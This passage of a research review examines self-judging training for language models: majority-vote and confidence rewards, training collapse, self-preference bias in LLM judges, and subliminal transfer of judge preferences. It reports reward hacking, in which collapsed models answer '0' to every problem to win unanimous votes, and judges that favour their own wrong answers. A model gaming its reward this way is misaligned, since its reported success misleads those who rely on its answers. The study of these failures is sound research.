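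The drift towards the favourite doesn't depend on a stable vote, however. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a single-author preprint, calculates the average update exactly for a simple case with two possible answers and three samples. Let answer A have probability $p$. A sample with answer A gets the reward unless both other samples are B, so its chance of reward is $1 - (1-p)^2$. For a sample with answer B, the chance is $1 - p^2$. The difference is $2p - 1$, and the average push on the log-odds of A works out as

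$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

At $p = 0.6$ the push is +0.048, even though B wins about 35 percent of the votes. At 0.4 it is −0.048, and at 0.5 it is zero. The push is strongest when $p$ is near 0.79 and weakens as the model becomes certain. So the answer the model currently favours gains on average, even though it loses some votes, but chance can still decide the outcome for a problem that starts near an even split.

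### Confidence as the reward

The theorem covers only majority vote. For confidence rewards, He and colleagues compared self-certainty with three alternatives. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the token chosen at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the entropy at that step, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
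|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final result that matches the most frequent one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability, $\prod_t \pi(y_t)$ | A high probability for the answer as a whole | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t)$ | Likely tokens on average | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H_t$ | Little uncertainty on average | Repetition |

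These failures follow from how each reward is calculated. Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer scores 0.12 and a 200-token answer scores less than one billionth. Averaging over the tokens removes that penalty but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. He and colleagues suggest that normalizing the probability reward for length would probably reduce its bias. But trajectory-level entropy is already a length-normalized version of that reward, and it failed because of repetition, which suggests that normalizing would replace one problem with another.

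This also weakens the general form of the argument. He and colleagues extend the theorem to other rewards with a proof sketch, which assumes that the more probable of two answers always earns the higher reward. That holds by definition when the reward is the answer's probability, but it can fail for a reward that averages over tokens when answers differ in length. An answer of two tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of 0.25, and one of ten tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of 0.11, but the longer, less likely answer has the higher average. They exempt self-certainty from the condition and say that it needs a separate analysis. Their claim that every reward of this kind sharpens the model's initial distribution is therefore proven only for votes, though it plausibly extends to the other rewards.

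### How accuracy rises and falls

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style math problems. He and colleagues ran the same training once with majority vote and once with reference answers, and tested both models on problems from three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first the model trained on votes did as well as the one trained on reference answers, or slightly better. Then their results diverged, and the vote-trained model's test accuracy fell while its reward from the vote kept climbing. The vote's rewards also agreed less and less often with those that reference answers would have given.

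He and colleagues then varied four settings to see whether poor tuning was to blame:

- **Samples per vote.** With 32 samples the model collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data.
- **Samples per gradient step.** Splitting each batch of 64 problems into steps of a single example caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later steps used rewards from an outdated model. One step per batch was the most stable.
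- **Sampling temperature.** Low temperatures, which make the samples more alike, led to unstable labels. Higher ones delayed the decline but lowered the peak.
- **The penalty for leaving the reference model.** It delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training noisier.

Taking more samples per vote made the collapse come sooner, even though it makes the vote a better estimate of the model's favourite answer. If noisy votes were the main problem, more samples should have helped. According to He and colleagues, more samples strengthen the signal, which drives the model to its favourite answer faster.

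Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that tuning affects when the model collapses but does not prevent it. They have good evidence that tuning affects the timing, but their evidence that it cannot prevent collapse comes mostly from one small model and one set of problems. Their appendix also reports a partial exception: self-certainty stayed stable across all the sample counts they tried, although it improved the model very little.

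Other groups have seen the same pattern. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority vote to train the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. With two of the sets, the model's peak accuracy on unseen competition problems matched, within statistical error, the peak from training with reference answers. With DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with reference answers, then collapsed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on MATH with majority vote.

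In another test, which bears directly on sharpening, Shafayat and colleagues used the untrained model's majority answers as fixed labels for the entire run. The trained model did about as well as one that voted afresh at every step, and training was much more stable. If repeated voting had been steadily improving the labels, the model trained on fixed labels should have done worse. Most of the benefit was apparently available from labels the model could supply before training began.

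### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

Average accuracy can't show whether training corrects mistakes or reinforces answers that were already right. He and colleagues therefore picked 25 random problems from MATH500, a standard test set, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, for 100 passes with eight samples per pass. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, so the experiment tests confidence rewards, not the theorem about votes. After each pass, they checked whether the greedy answer and the highest-reward sample were each correct.

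Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong.

The three exceptions also fit the idea of sharpening. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward sample was correct for most of training, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. The model was already most confident in correct solutions, but greedy decoding missed them, much as it misses the answer starting with B in the example above. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward sample kept switching between right and wrong. The correctness of the model's most confident answers predicts the outcome, and greedy decoding isn't always a good guide to that.

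A sample of 25 is enough to show that corrections are uncommon in this setting, but too small to estimate how uncommon. The design also isolates each problem, whereas ordinary training mixes thousands of problems that all change the same weights. He and colleagues found that copies trained on a single problem whose high-reward answers were mostly wrong could still improve on other problems.

### Where sharpening doesn't explain the results

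Taken literally, the theorem implies that accuracy on the training problems should plateau rather than fall towards zero. The model ends up giving each problem's initial majority answer in every sample, so accuracy should settle at the share of problems whose initial majority answer was right.

In the worst runs, self-judging does only strengthen what the model already prefers. Shafayat and colleagues found that their collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had pointed out that a model could earn the full majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows Qwen2.5-3B doing this after 846 steps of training on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a given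 solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel and again answered 0. All the samples agreed, so the reward was 1.0.

The model didn't start out favouring 0 for the mass of sucrose. For it to end up favouring 0, the winning answer must have changed, which violates the theorem's first assumption. Ding makes the same criticism, that a theory of single problems can't explain why all problems should drift towards one common answer. Ding's explanation is that problems share weights, so training on every problem reinforces a small bias towards one answer. Sharpening therefore explains the early rise in accuracy much better than the eventual collapse.

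Some results also exceed what the theorem allows. In an appendix, He and colleagues report training two models with majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and testing them on the same problems. If training only concentrated each model on its initial majority answers, a single sample from the trained model should be about as accurate as a majority vote over many samples from the original. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vote over 1,024 samples from the original model was right 50.8 percent of the time, while single answers after training were right 68.1 percent of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 37.3 percent for the vote to 48.9 percent for single answers. With only 30 problems, the larger gap amounts to about five problems, but He and colleagues regard it as a real gain in ability. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that such rewards amplify existing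 preferences and discover nothing new.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggests why a wrong majority vote need not push accuracy on its own problem towards 0. An ordinary training step adds up the gradients of many problems and applies the sum to the shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. One batch included 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong. By a first-order estimate, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. This protection requires that the errors on different problems don't all push in the same direction.

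The evidence for He and colleagues' view is strong when a model trains on a single problem. In a mixed batch, what the model gets right on other problems can move it away from its preferred answer to one, so "strengthening existing preferences" does not always mean reinforcing the preferred answer to each problem. The information still comes from the model, so Huang and colleagues' broader point holds. But in the same paper's longer runs, models trained on reference answers still finished with higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems, and majority-vote training mainly improved the accuracy of single samples.

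### Collapse as a measuring tool

The reliable way to find out which base model will benefit most from training with reference answers is to train every candidate, which takes a lot of compute. He and colleagues propose a shortcut called the *Model Collapse Step*. They train each candidate on majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of samples for which the vote and the reference answer give the same reward. It gets close to zero only when, on nearly every problem, nearly all of the model's samples give the same wrong answer.

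The reasoning is that a model whose confident answers are mostly correct should last longer before collapsing. He and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and compared the step at which each one collapsed with its gain on AIME 2024 after ordinary training with reference answers. Models that lasted longer gained more. The collapse step also predicted this gain better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and its chance of solving it in one. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

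The measure looks useful for ranking candidates, but the evidence covers only seven models. At the fast settings, they collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Because three of these values are close together and the other four are much higher, a strong correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. He and colleagues also found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base took longer to collapse than Qwen3-4B-Base, and that a 3-billion-parameter model from another family took longer than the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. These results count against using the measure to judge how well a model can be trained, since the larger model in a family is usually the better one to start from.

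He and colleagues also say an advantage of the method is that it needs no reference answers. This is true of the training, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the vote's rewards with the correct ones. Someone would still need reference answers, or a substitute signal, to know when the threshold had been reached.

### What applies to written judgements

The theorem by He and colleagues doesn't cover written grades. They also train models that check their own puzzle solutions in writing, but they exclude general self-rewarding methods, such as that of Yuan and colleagues, from their analysis. The theorem therefore can't show whether those methods teach a model anything. Parts of the reasoning still apply, because the closed-form optimum holds for any reward that assigns a number to an answer, and Huang and colleagues explicitly include models acting as judges among the sources of such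 a reward. If the judge's grades stay fixed, repeated updates concentrate the model on the answer with the highest grade. Accuracy on that problem then goes to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong.

The judge's preferred answer need not be the most common one, however. In the earlier problem, where a wrong answer leads with 40 percent and the right one has 35, majority vote reduces the right answer to 4 percent in three rounds. If the model instead reads each solution and passes only the right one, the right answer rises to 59, 80 and then 92 percent over three rounds with the same $\beta$. Its starting share affects only how long it takes to become dominant. He and colleagues' central claim, that the first majority decides the outcome, doesn't apply here.

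The starting share does matter if it is very small. The optimum multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever grade it would get. The judge can also grade only what the actor writes, so if a correct solution appears once in 10,000 attempts, a loop that samples four answers per prompt will almost never include it. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this limit when the reward is the model's own log-probability. In the worst case, the number of samples that any method needs grows with the starting model's condition number, the quantity from Fu and colleagues' proof that is large when a model is unsure of its most likely answer. Huang and colleagues' positive results assume that the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability, and written judging needs something similar.

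The self-reinforcing part of the argument is the least certain to carry over from majority voting to written grades. Under majority vote, an answer that becomes more common is more likely to win the next vote, but a frozen judge's written grade doesn't depend on how common the answer has become. When actor and judge share weights, training may change the grades too, but no theorem establishes in which direction. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the judge drifted towards higher scores overall, which weakened the signal without necessarily favouring common answers. In Zhou and colleagues' plain loop on Mistral-7B, written verdicts agreed only at chance level with the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. He and colleagues' argument needs a much closer link between reward and confidence. However, the verdicts were also right only half the time, so this result is weak evidence about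 a competent judge.

Self-judging would strengthen what the model already prefers if the judge gave higher grades to answers simply because the model was likely to write them. Each update would make those answers more common, and the judge would keep grading them highly, much as training on a majority vote reinforces the most common answer. Researchers can test for this by comparing a model's grades for its own answers with its grades for equally good answers from other models.

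## The view that a model favours its own answers, and whether another judge does better

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that a self-improvement loop could train a model to satisfy its own preferences without making it better at the task. Many experiments have tested for self-preference, and recent controls have reduced the estimates considerably. Far fewer have tested whether it harms a model trained on its own judgements.

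### Deserved and undeserved votes

In the usual test for self-preference, a judge compares one of its own answers with another model's answer to the same question and picks the better one. A judge that picks its own answer 70 percent of the time isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. The test therefore needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as reference answers, the results of running code, human rankings, or the votes of unrelated models.

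Suppose a model judges its own answers against another model's on 100 questions. According to the reference answers, the judge's answer is better on 60 questions and the other model's is better on 40. The judge picks its own answer 70 times, on 54 of the 60 questions where it is better and on 16 of the 40 where it is worse. Most of the 70 picks are correct, and the overall bias is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points.

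Those 10 points combine two errors that partly cancel out. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the bias as

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot \text{ILSP} \;-\; \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP}).$$

Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, here 0.6. ILSP, for "illegitimate self-preference", is how often the judge votes for itself when its answer is worse, here 16 out of 40, or 0.4. LSP is how often it votes for itself when its answer is better, here 54 out of 60, or 0.9. The undeserved votes add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the deserved votes it withheld subtract 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which leaves an overall bias of 0.10. A judge could give itself many undeserved votes and still have no overall bias, if it withheld as many deserved ones. For this reason Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP.

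A similar correction works for grades. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the scores a judge gives its own answers and subtracts "gold" judgements, which stand in for the answers' real quality. By this measure, a model that writes excellent answers and grades them highly shows no bias.

### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published an early and influential study of self-preference in 2024, using summaries of news articles. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models recognized and favoured their own text, that stronger recognition went with stronger bias, and that fine-tuning increased both. This suggests that a judge favours its own writing because it recognizes it as its own.

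Another proposed cause is that a judge prefers text it finds probable, which its own answers usually are because it generated them. The judge wouldn't need to recognise its own answers, and it would also favour another model's answer if the wording was close to what it would have written. For self-judging, this would be the more serious problem, because written grades would then strengthen what the model already prefers, as the previous section explained.

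Several results are at least as consistent with familiarity as with recognition. *Beyond the Surface* reports that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training both influence the bias and can help reduce it. Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour other models from their own family, which tend to write alike. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Whether the judges saw the models' names accounted for only about 8 percent of the bias.

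This last result shows that a judge doesn't need a name on an answer to favour it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's also biases verdicts. The medical study doesn't prove favouritism, because the outside judges may disagree with the judge about medicine. In a self-judging loop, a mistaken belief about a treatment would do harm even if the judge didn't favour its own writing.

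### The same judge on another model's mistakes

A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which is correct. Inability is a likely explanation, since the questions that a model answers wrongly tend to be the ones it finds hard. To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge, the question and the rival's answer the same, and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The new comparison includes nothing the judge wrote. If the judge still picks the wrong answer about as often, self-preference can't be the reason. The measure is

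$$\Delta s_J = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R),$$

where $s_J(x, A, B)$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $A$ over answer $B$ to question $x$. Here $o_J$ is the judge's own answer, $o_K$ is the other model's equally wrong answer, and $o_R$ is the rival's better one. In the earlier example, the judge gave itself 16 undeserved votes on 40 questions. If it gives 14 votes to other models' inferior answers to the same questions, only 2 of the 16 votes, or 5 percentage points, count as self-preference.

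Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference they had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The average reduction was 98.76 percent on MATH500, the set of mathematics problems from the previous section. The signal was much stronger on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where 7 of 11 models still showed significant self-preference. For both tests, this table gives the rate at which each judge picked its own wrong answer, and how far that rate exceeded the rate for other models' wrong answers, in percentage points:

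| Judge | MATH500, own wrong answer | MATH500, excess | MMLU, own wrong answer | MMLU, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7% | 9.4 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7% | −2.8 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1% | 12.4 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
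| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3% | −2.1 | 46.8% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.8% | −1.6 | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 1.4 | 43.2% | 0.9 |

The 98.76 percent figure overstates the effect on MATH500. It is an average of relative changes, so the seven models that ended up below zero count as reductions of more than 100 percent and offset the models that kept a clear preference. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points. The samples were also small, with 20 to 144 wrong answers per model. The 9.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B just missed statistical significance, but they came from only 29 answers.

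The starting figure also doesn't measure bias. A judge that voted at random would have no self-preference, but it would pick its own wrong answer half the time, and the control would then reduce its measured self-preference by 100 percent. The averages in percentage points are easier to interpret. On MATH500, the 11 judges chose their own wrong answer an average of 39 percent of the time, 2 points more often than they chose another model's. On MMLU, they chose their own 49 percent of the time, about 7 points more often than another model's.

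On MMLU the excess grows with model size in all three families. Larger models usually judge better, so poor judging ability does not easily explain the pattern. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that later training may have given the models stylistic preferences that show up in their answers. Favouring those answers would again be a kind of familiarity.

Their experiments with reasoning are further evidence that the problem occurs in mathematics. When the judges reasoned step by step before voting, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B favoured their own wrong answers on MATH500 by 18.9 and 18.4 points, in runs that included 148 and 122 wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B was still harder on its own mistakes than on other models'. The results with reasoning are probably more relevant to training loops, where judges often write a justification before they give a score, as Yuan and colleagues' judge did.

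The control weakened the evidence of self-preference most for the summaries from the 2024 study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than inferior summaries by other models. This result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior, and it doesn't test whether recognition and preference are related. But it removes most of the reason to think that these two models favoured their own summaries.

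One objection to the control is that a judge may find its own mistake more plausible than a different mistake by another model. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues tested for self-preference using objective criteria. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as to avoid commas, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with test cases. In both, a program checks whether an answer meets each requirement. The team asked 12 judges to make the same checks, one requirement at a time, and measured how often each judge marked a failed requirement as met. They then divided this rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from other model families. A judge that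 wrongly passed 15 percent of its own failures and 10 percent of the others' would have a ratio of 1.5.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. The effect was clearer on LiveCodeBench, where eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5's verdicts were right 97 percent of the time. If a judge almost never passes other models' failed code, even a modest error rate on its own failed code gives a large ratio. GPT-5 also tends to fail only on hard problems, and the misunderstanding that leads it to write a faulty program may also stop it from seeing the fault. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but unlike Roytburg and colleagues' control, their ratio doesn't hold the question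 fixed.

They also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so the team used the majority vote of five large judges from different companies as the standard. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points too high. But Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite bias, wrongly passing its own failures only 0.71 times as often as other models' failures.

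Self-preference also depends on how the judge gives its verdict. On IFEval, it was much stronger when the judge chose between two answers than when the judge checked requirements one by one. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

### When every candidate comes from the same model

These tests measure whether a judge favours its own answers over another model's. In most self-judging loops the actor writes all the candidates, so the judge never makes that comparison, and a preference that applies equally to all its answers has no effect on training. If the judge adds a point to each of the four explanations of tides because it wrote them, their grades go from 3, 5, 2 and 4 to 4, 6, 3 and 5. B is still the best answer and C the worst, so DPO trains on the same pair. The average also rises by a point, so each answer gets the same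 push from the policy gradient as before.

A model's preference for its own answers can affect training when the judge gives absolute verdicts. If a loop keeps every answer the judge passes, a judge that is lenient towards its own answers will let more wrong ones through. The preference can also affect training when the loop mixes the actor's answers with those of other models, because the judge may then reject their better answers.

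A model that judges only its own answers could still favour some of them more than others. If familiarity causes self-preference, the model's most typical answers would get the largest bonus. A researcher could test this by comparing the grades the model gives to equally good answers of its own, some typical and some unusual. The comparisons between models by Roytburg and colleagues and by Pombal and colleagues don't measure this variation.

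Roytburg and colleagues' result is reassuring about favouritism but not about the accuracy of the training signal, because the control that makes self-preference look small also removes errors that matter for training. If a judge can't tell a wrong answer from a right one on hard questions, it will reinforce wrong answers, whether or not it favours its own. On MMLU, the judges preferred their own wrong answers to correct ones about half the time.

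### Training with a different judge

A clean way to test whether another judge does better would be to train the same actor twice, with the same prompts and method. The actor would judge its own answers in one run, and an unrelated model that is as accurate as the actor at judging those answers would do so in the other. Reference answers or human ratings would then show which run produced the better model. No published experiment seems to do this. In the available comparisons, the judges differ in ability as well as in how closely they are related to the actor.

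In their work on AI feedback, Lee and colleagues compared two judges for training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarize Reddit posts. Human raters preferred the trained model to its starting point 71 percent of the time when the judge was a much larger PaLM 2, and 68 percent when the judge was the same size as the actor. The smaller judge was weaker and more closely related to the actor, and if both were disadvantages, together they lowered the preference rate by only about three points. However, the smaller judge wasn't the actor itself, since the two had been fine-tuned differently, and both judges belonged to the PaLM 2 family. The *Grad2Reward* experiment also found little difference between self-judging and much larger judges. Neither result suggests that self-preference does great harm, but other differences between the judges could hide a small harm.

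The judge that researchers choose to measure the outcome of such comparisons may also be biased. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a setup in which a generator writes training data, a student learns from it, and a judge scores the student. If the judge is related to the generator, it may inflate the student's scores because the student has picked up the generator's habits. *Preference Leakage* defines the effect as the increase over the score from an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. This bias affects evaluation and can occur even if no judge supplied a training signal. A model trained on its own judgements therefore shouldn't be scored by itself or a closely related model. The risk is lower when GPT-4 scores a Llama model trained on Llama judgements.

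*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing only the judge. Kim and Choi gave a judge an artificial preference for one animal over another. Small student models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote invented words or lists of numbers that mentioned neither animal, and learned only from the judge's scores. Kim and Choi then checked whether the students' own preferences had moved towards the judge's.

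When the judge was the student's own base model with the added preference, the student's preferences moved toward the judge's in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, animals and type of text. Kim and Choi then changed only the judge, using one from another model family or one with 8 billion parameters, and detected no transfer in any of these combinations. Those judges also had the preference, and it influenced their scores, but it raised the scores of different texts, and rewarding those texts didn't move the student's preferences in the same direction.

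A judge's incidental preferences therefore seem to reach a student more easily when the two are the same model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found a similar transfer when a biased judge with the student's architecture chose preference pairs, though the effect was uneven across animals. In ordinary self-judging, judge and actor start with the same preferences, so training would probably strengthen them. That agrees with the sharpening view but is harder to reconcile with Liu's claim that judging itself keeps an agent's preferences stable, which the next section discusses.

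There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this experiment. The effects were tiny. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7 percent between the students of opposing judges, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. The judge's score was the probability it gave to the student's text, not a written verdict, so a judge that was the student's own model gave scores that almost exactly tracked the student's own probabilities. Kim and Choi also did not match the judges for ability. Because they planted the preference, the experiment measures how a judge's bias spreads, not how much bias an ordinary judge has.

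It is also unclear whether the judge should change during training. Simonds and colleagues kept the judge frozen and Yuan and colleagues updated it, but they trained different models on different tasks. There seems to be no published comparison where the only difference is whether the judge is updated.

### Choosing repairs by running them

In another kind of evaluation, the agent itself is a better source of judgement than a stronger model. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied agents that had failed at a multi-step task. A *repair* replaces one action in the failed attempt, and the agent continues from there. To find the best repair, a researcher can try each one several times and count the successes. Liao and Liang asked whether it matters which model completes the task in those trials.

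They define the value of a repair for an executor $e$ as

$$R_e(r) = p_e(h_t, a') - p_e(h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the original action and $a'$ is its replacement. Each $p_e$ is the probability that $e$ goes on to succeed. Suppose an agent looking for an egg succeeds in 10 percent of runs if it opens a cupboard as before, and in 70 percent if it goes to the fridge. The repair is worth 0.6 to that agent. A stronger model that finds the egg either way gains nothing from it, so its trial runs give no reason to choose the fridge.

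The main tests used 60 failures by Qwen2.5 7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Repairs chosen from the agent's own trial runs raised its chance of success by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.12 for repairs chosen at random, so careful selection added about 0.71 (calculated before rounding). When the larger Qwen2.5 14B did the trial runs, 0.25 of that gain was lost, and when Llama 3.1 8B did them, 0.07 was lost. The 14B model's choices improved only slowly with more runs, and with 20 runs per repair they were about as good as the 7B agent's choices with one.

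Liao and Liang then fine-tuned the 7B agent for one round on 558 repairs that its own runs had confirmed. The four resulting successors succeeded on their own from the same points in 21 to 46 percent of runs, up from 12 percent for the original agent. They were very poor at choosing repairs for the original agent. Their choices lost between 0.55 and 0.60, which is 77 to 84 percent of the value of selection. A repair chosen by a successor improved the original agent's chances by a little over 0.2, while the agent's own choice would have improved them by about 0.8.

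Much of this happened because the successors no longer needed a repair at 73 to 82 percent of the points where the original agent did. But the loss was still 0.48 to 0.55 in attempts where the successor itself failed more than half the time at the point that mattered most, so fine-tuning had apparently also changed which repairs made a difference. In the other direction, the successors lost only 0.02 to 0.05 with the original agent's choices, though even the best selection gained them no more than 0.17.

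Liao and Liang hadn't planned to include the first two successors, but they fixed the test for the other two in advance, and the result held. The evidence still comes from one round of training in one environment. On τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, a successor trained in a similar way didn't measurably change, and its runs contradicted the old labels no more often than repeated runs of the original agent did. How soon old evaluations become outdated probably depends on how much training changes the agent's behaviour.

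This is evaluation by acting, which differs from a written judgement in two ways. First, the environment determines whether a run succeeds, so the signal includes truth from outside the model. Second, the question is which repair the agent itself can use, and its own runs test that more directly than another agent's could. Whether an explanation of tides is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the agent's advantage gives no reason to expect a model to grade its own explanations well.

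Liao and Liang also had the 7B agent choose repairs by reading the log of its failed attempt, on a separate set of 30 ALFWorld failures. These choices were 0.74 worse than those based on its own runs of the repairs, while random choices were 0.75 worse. The agent could pick good repairs by trying them, but its choices were barely better than random when it only read the log.

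## The view that self-judging keeps preferences from drifting between text and images

An agent that learns which way of answering wins on text questions may also use it on image questions, where another approach could work better. According to Liu, this effect is strong when another model judges the agent's answers and almost absent when the agent judges its own. Liu first called the effect "contagion" and later "coupling", and recommended self-judging to prevent it.

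This claim is about stability, so it could be true even if the agent's preferences were bad. It is easy to confuse with a much less interesting result, in which the agent has nothing to carry over to images because it learned nothing from text. The direct evidence comes from small experiments that Liu ran in May and June 2026. The API calls for the main study cost about $28.

### Eleven instructions and sixteen questions

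The actor in nearly all of these experiments is DeepSeek-chat, a commercial model that Liu used only with text. Training changes only the table from the opening section, which sets how often the agent picks each of its 11 strategies. Liu reports that a strategy's weight rises by 8 percent when its answer beats the step-by-step baseline and falls by 4 percent when it loses.

A strategy is a one-sentence instruction placed before the task. Liu intended eight for text, such as deriving the answer from first principles or citing evidence, and three for images, such as forming a mental picture first. The tasks appear in *EPC* (2026), an anonymous paper that turns the procedure into a standard protocol. Eight are text tasks, such as explaining why the sky is blue or how a vaccine works, and eight are visual tasks, such as describing how to compose a photograph of a sunset or saying what makes a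 logo memorable.

These visual tasks contain no images, so in most of the experiments, moving from text to images means moving from written questions about science and economics to written questions about art and design. Liu acknowledges this as a serious limitation, since a model can't ground its answer in an image it hasn't been given. One condition used real photographs, but only the judge received them.

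The standard prompt in *EPC* also shows the judge only the name of each strategy and the first 300 characters of each answer, and the judge must reply with a single letter. Step-by-step answers in a sample that Liu measured averaged 1,428 characters, so a judge with this prompt would see about a fifth of a typical one. Its verdict could depend on the opening lines or on the strategy name, such as "step_by_step".

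### Four phases and three measures

To find out whether preferences carry over, Liu trains the table in four phases, normally of 30 rounds each:

1. **Text.** Start with equal weights and train on text tasks. Call the result $w_T$.
2. **Visual.** Start again with equal weights and train on visual tasks, which gives $w_V$.
3. **Text, then visual.** Start from $w_T$ and train on visual tasks, which gives $w_{T\to V}$.
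4. **Visual, then text.** Start from $w_V$ and train on text tasks, which gives $w_{V\to T}$.

If the text training left no trace, the table from phase 3 should look like the one from phase 2. The *coupling coefficient* measures how far apart they are:

$$\gamma_{T\to V} = \frac{\lVert w_{T\to V} - w_V \rVert_2}{\lVert w_V \rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose there were only three strategies, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after visual training alone, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after text and then visual training. The distance between the tables is 0.57 and the length of the first is 0.66, so $\gamma$ is about 0.85. Liu treats values above 0.5 as substantial transfer. The coefficient for the other direction, $\gamma_{V\to T}$, compares phase 4 with phase 1 in the same way.

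Because $\gamma$ can exceed 1, Liu also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a fixed upper limit:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It compares each table with the average of the two. Identical tables score 0, and tables with no strategy in common score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The tables in the example score about 0.10.

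The third measure describes a single table. Liu's *Preference Collapse Index* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, which for 11 weights that add up to 1 equals

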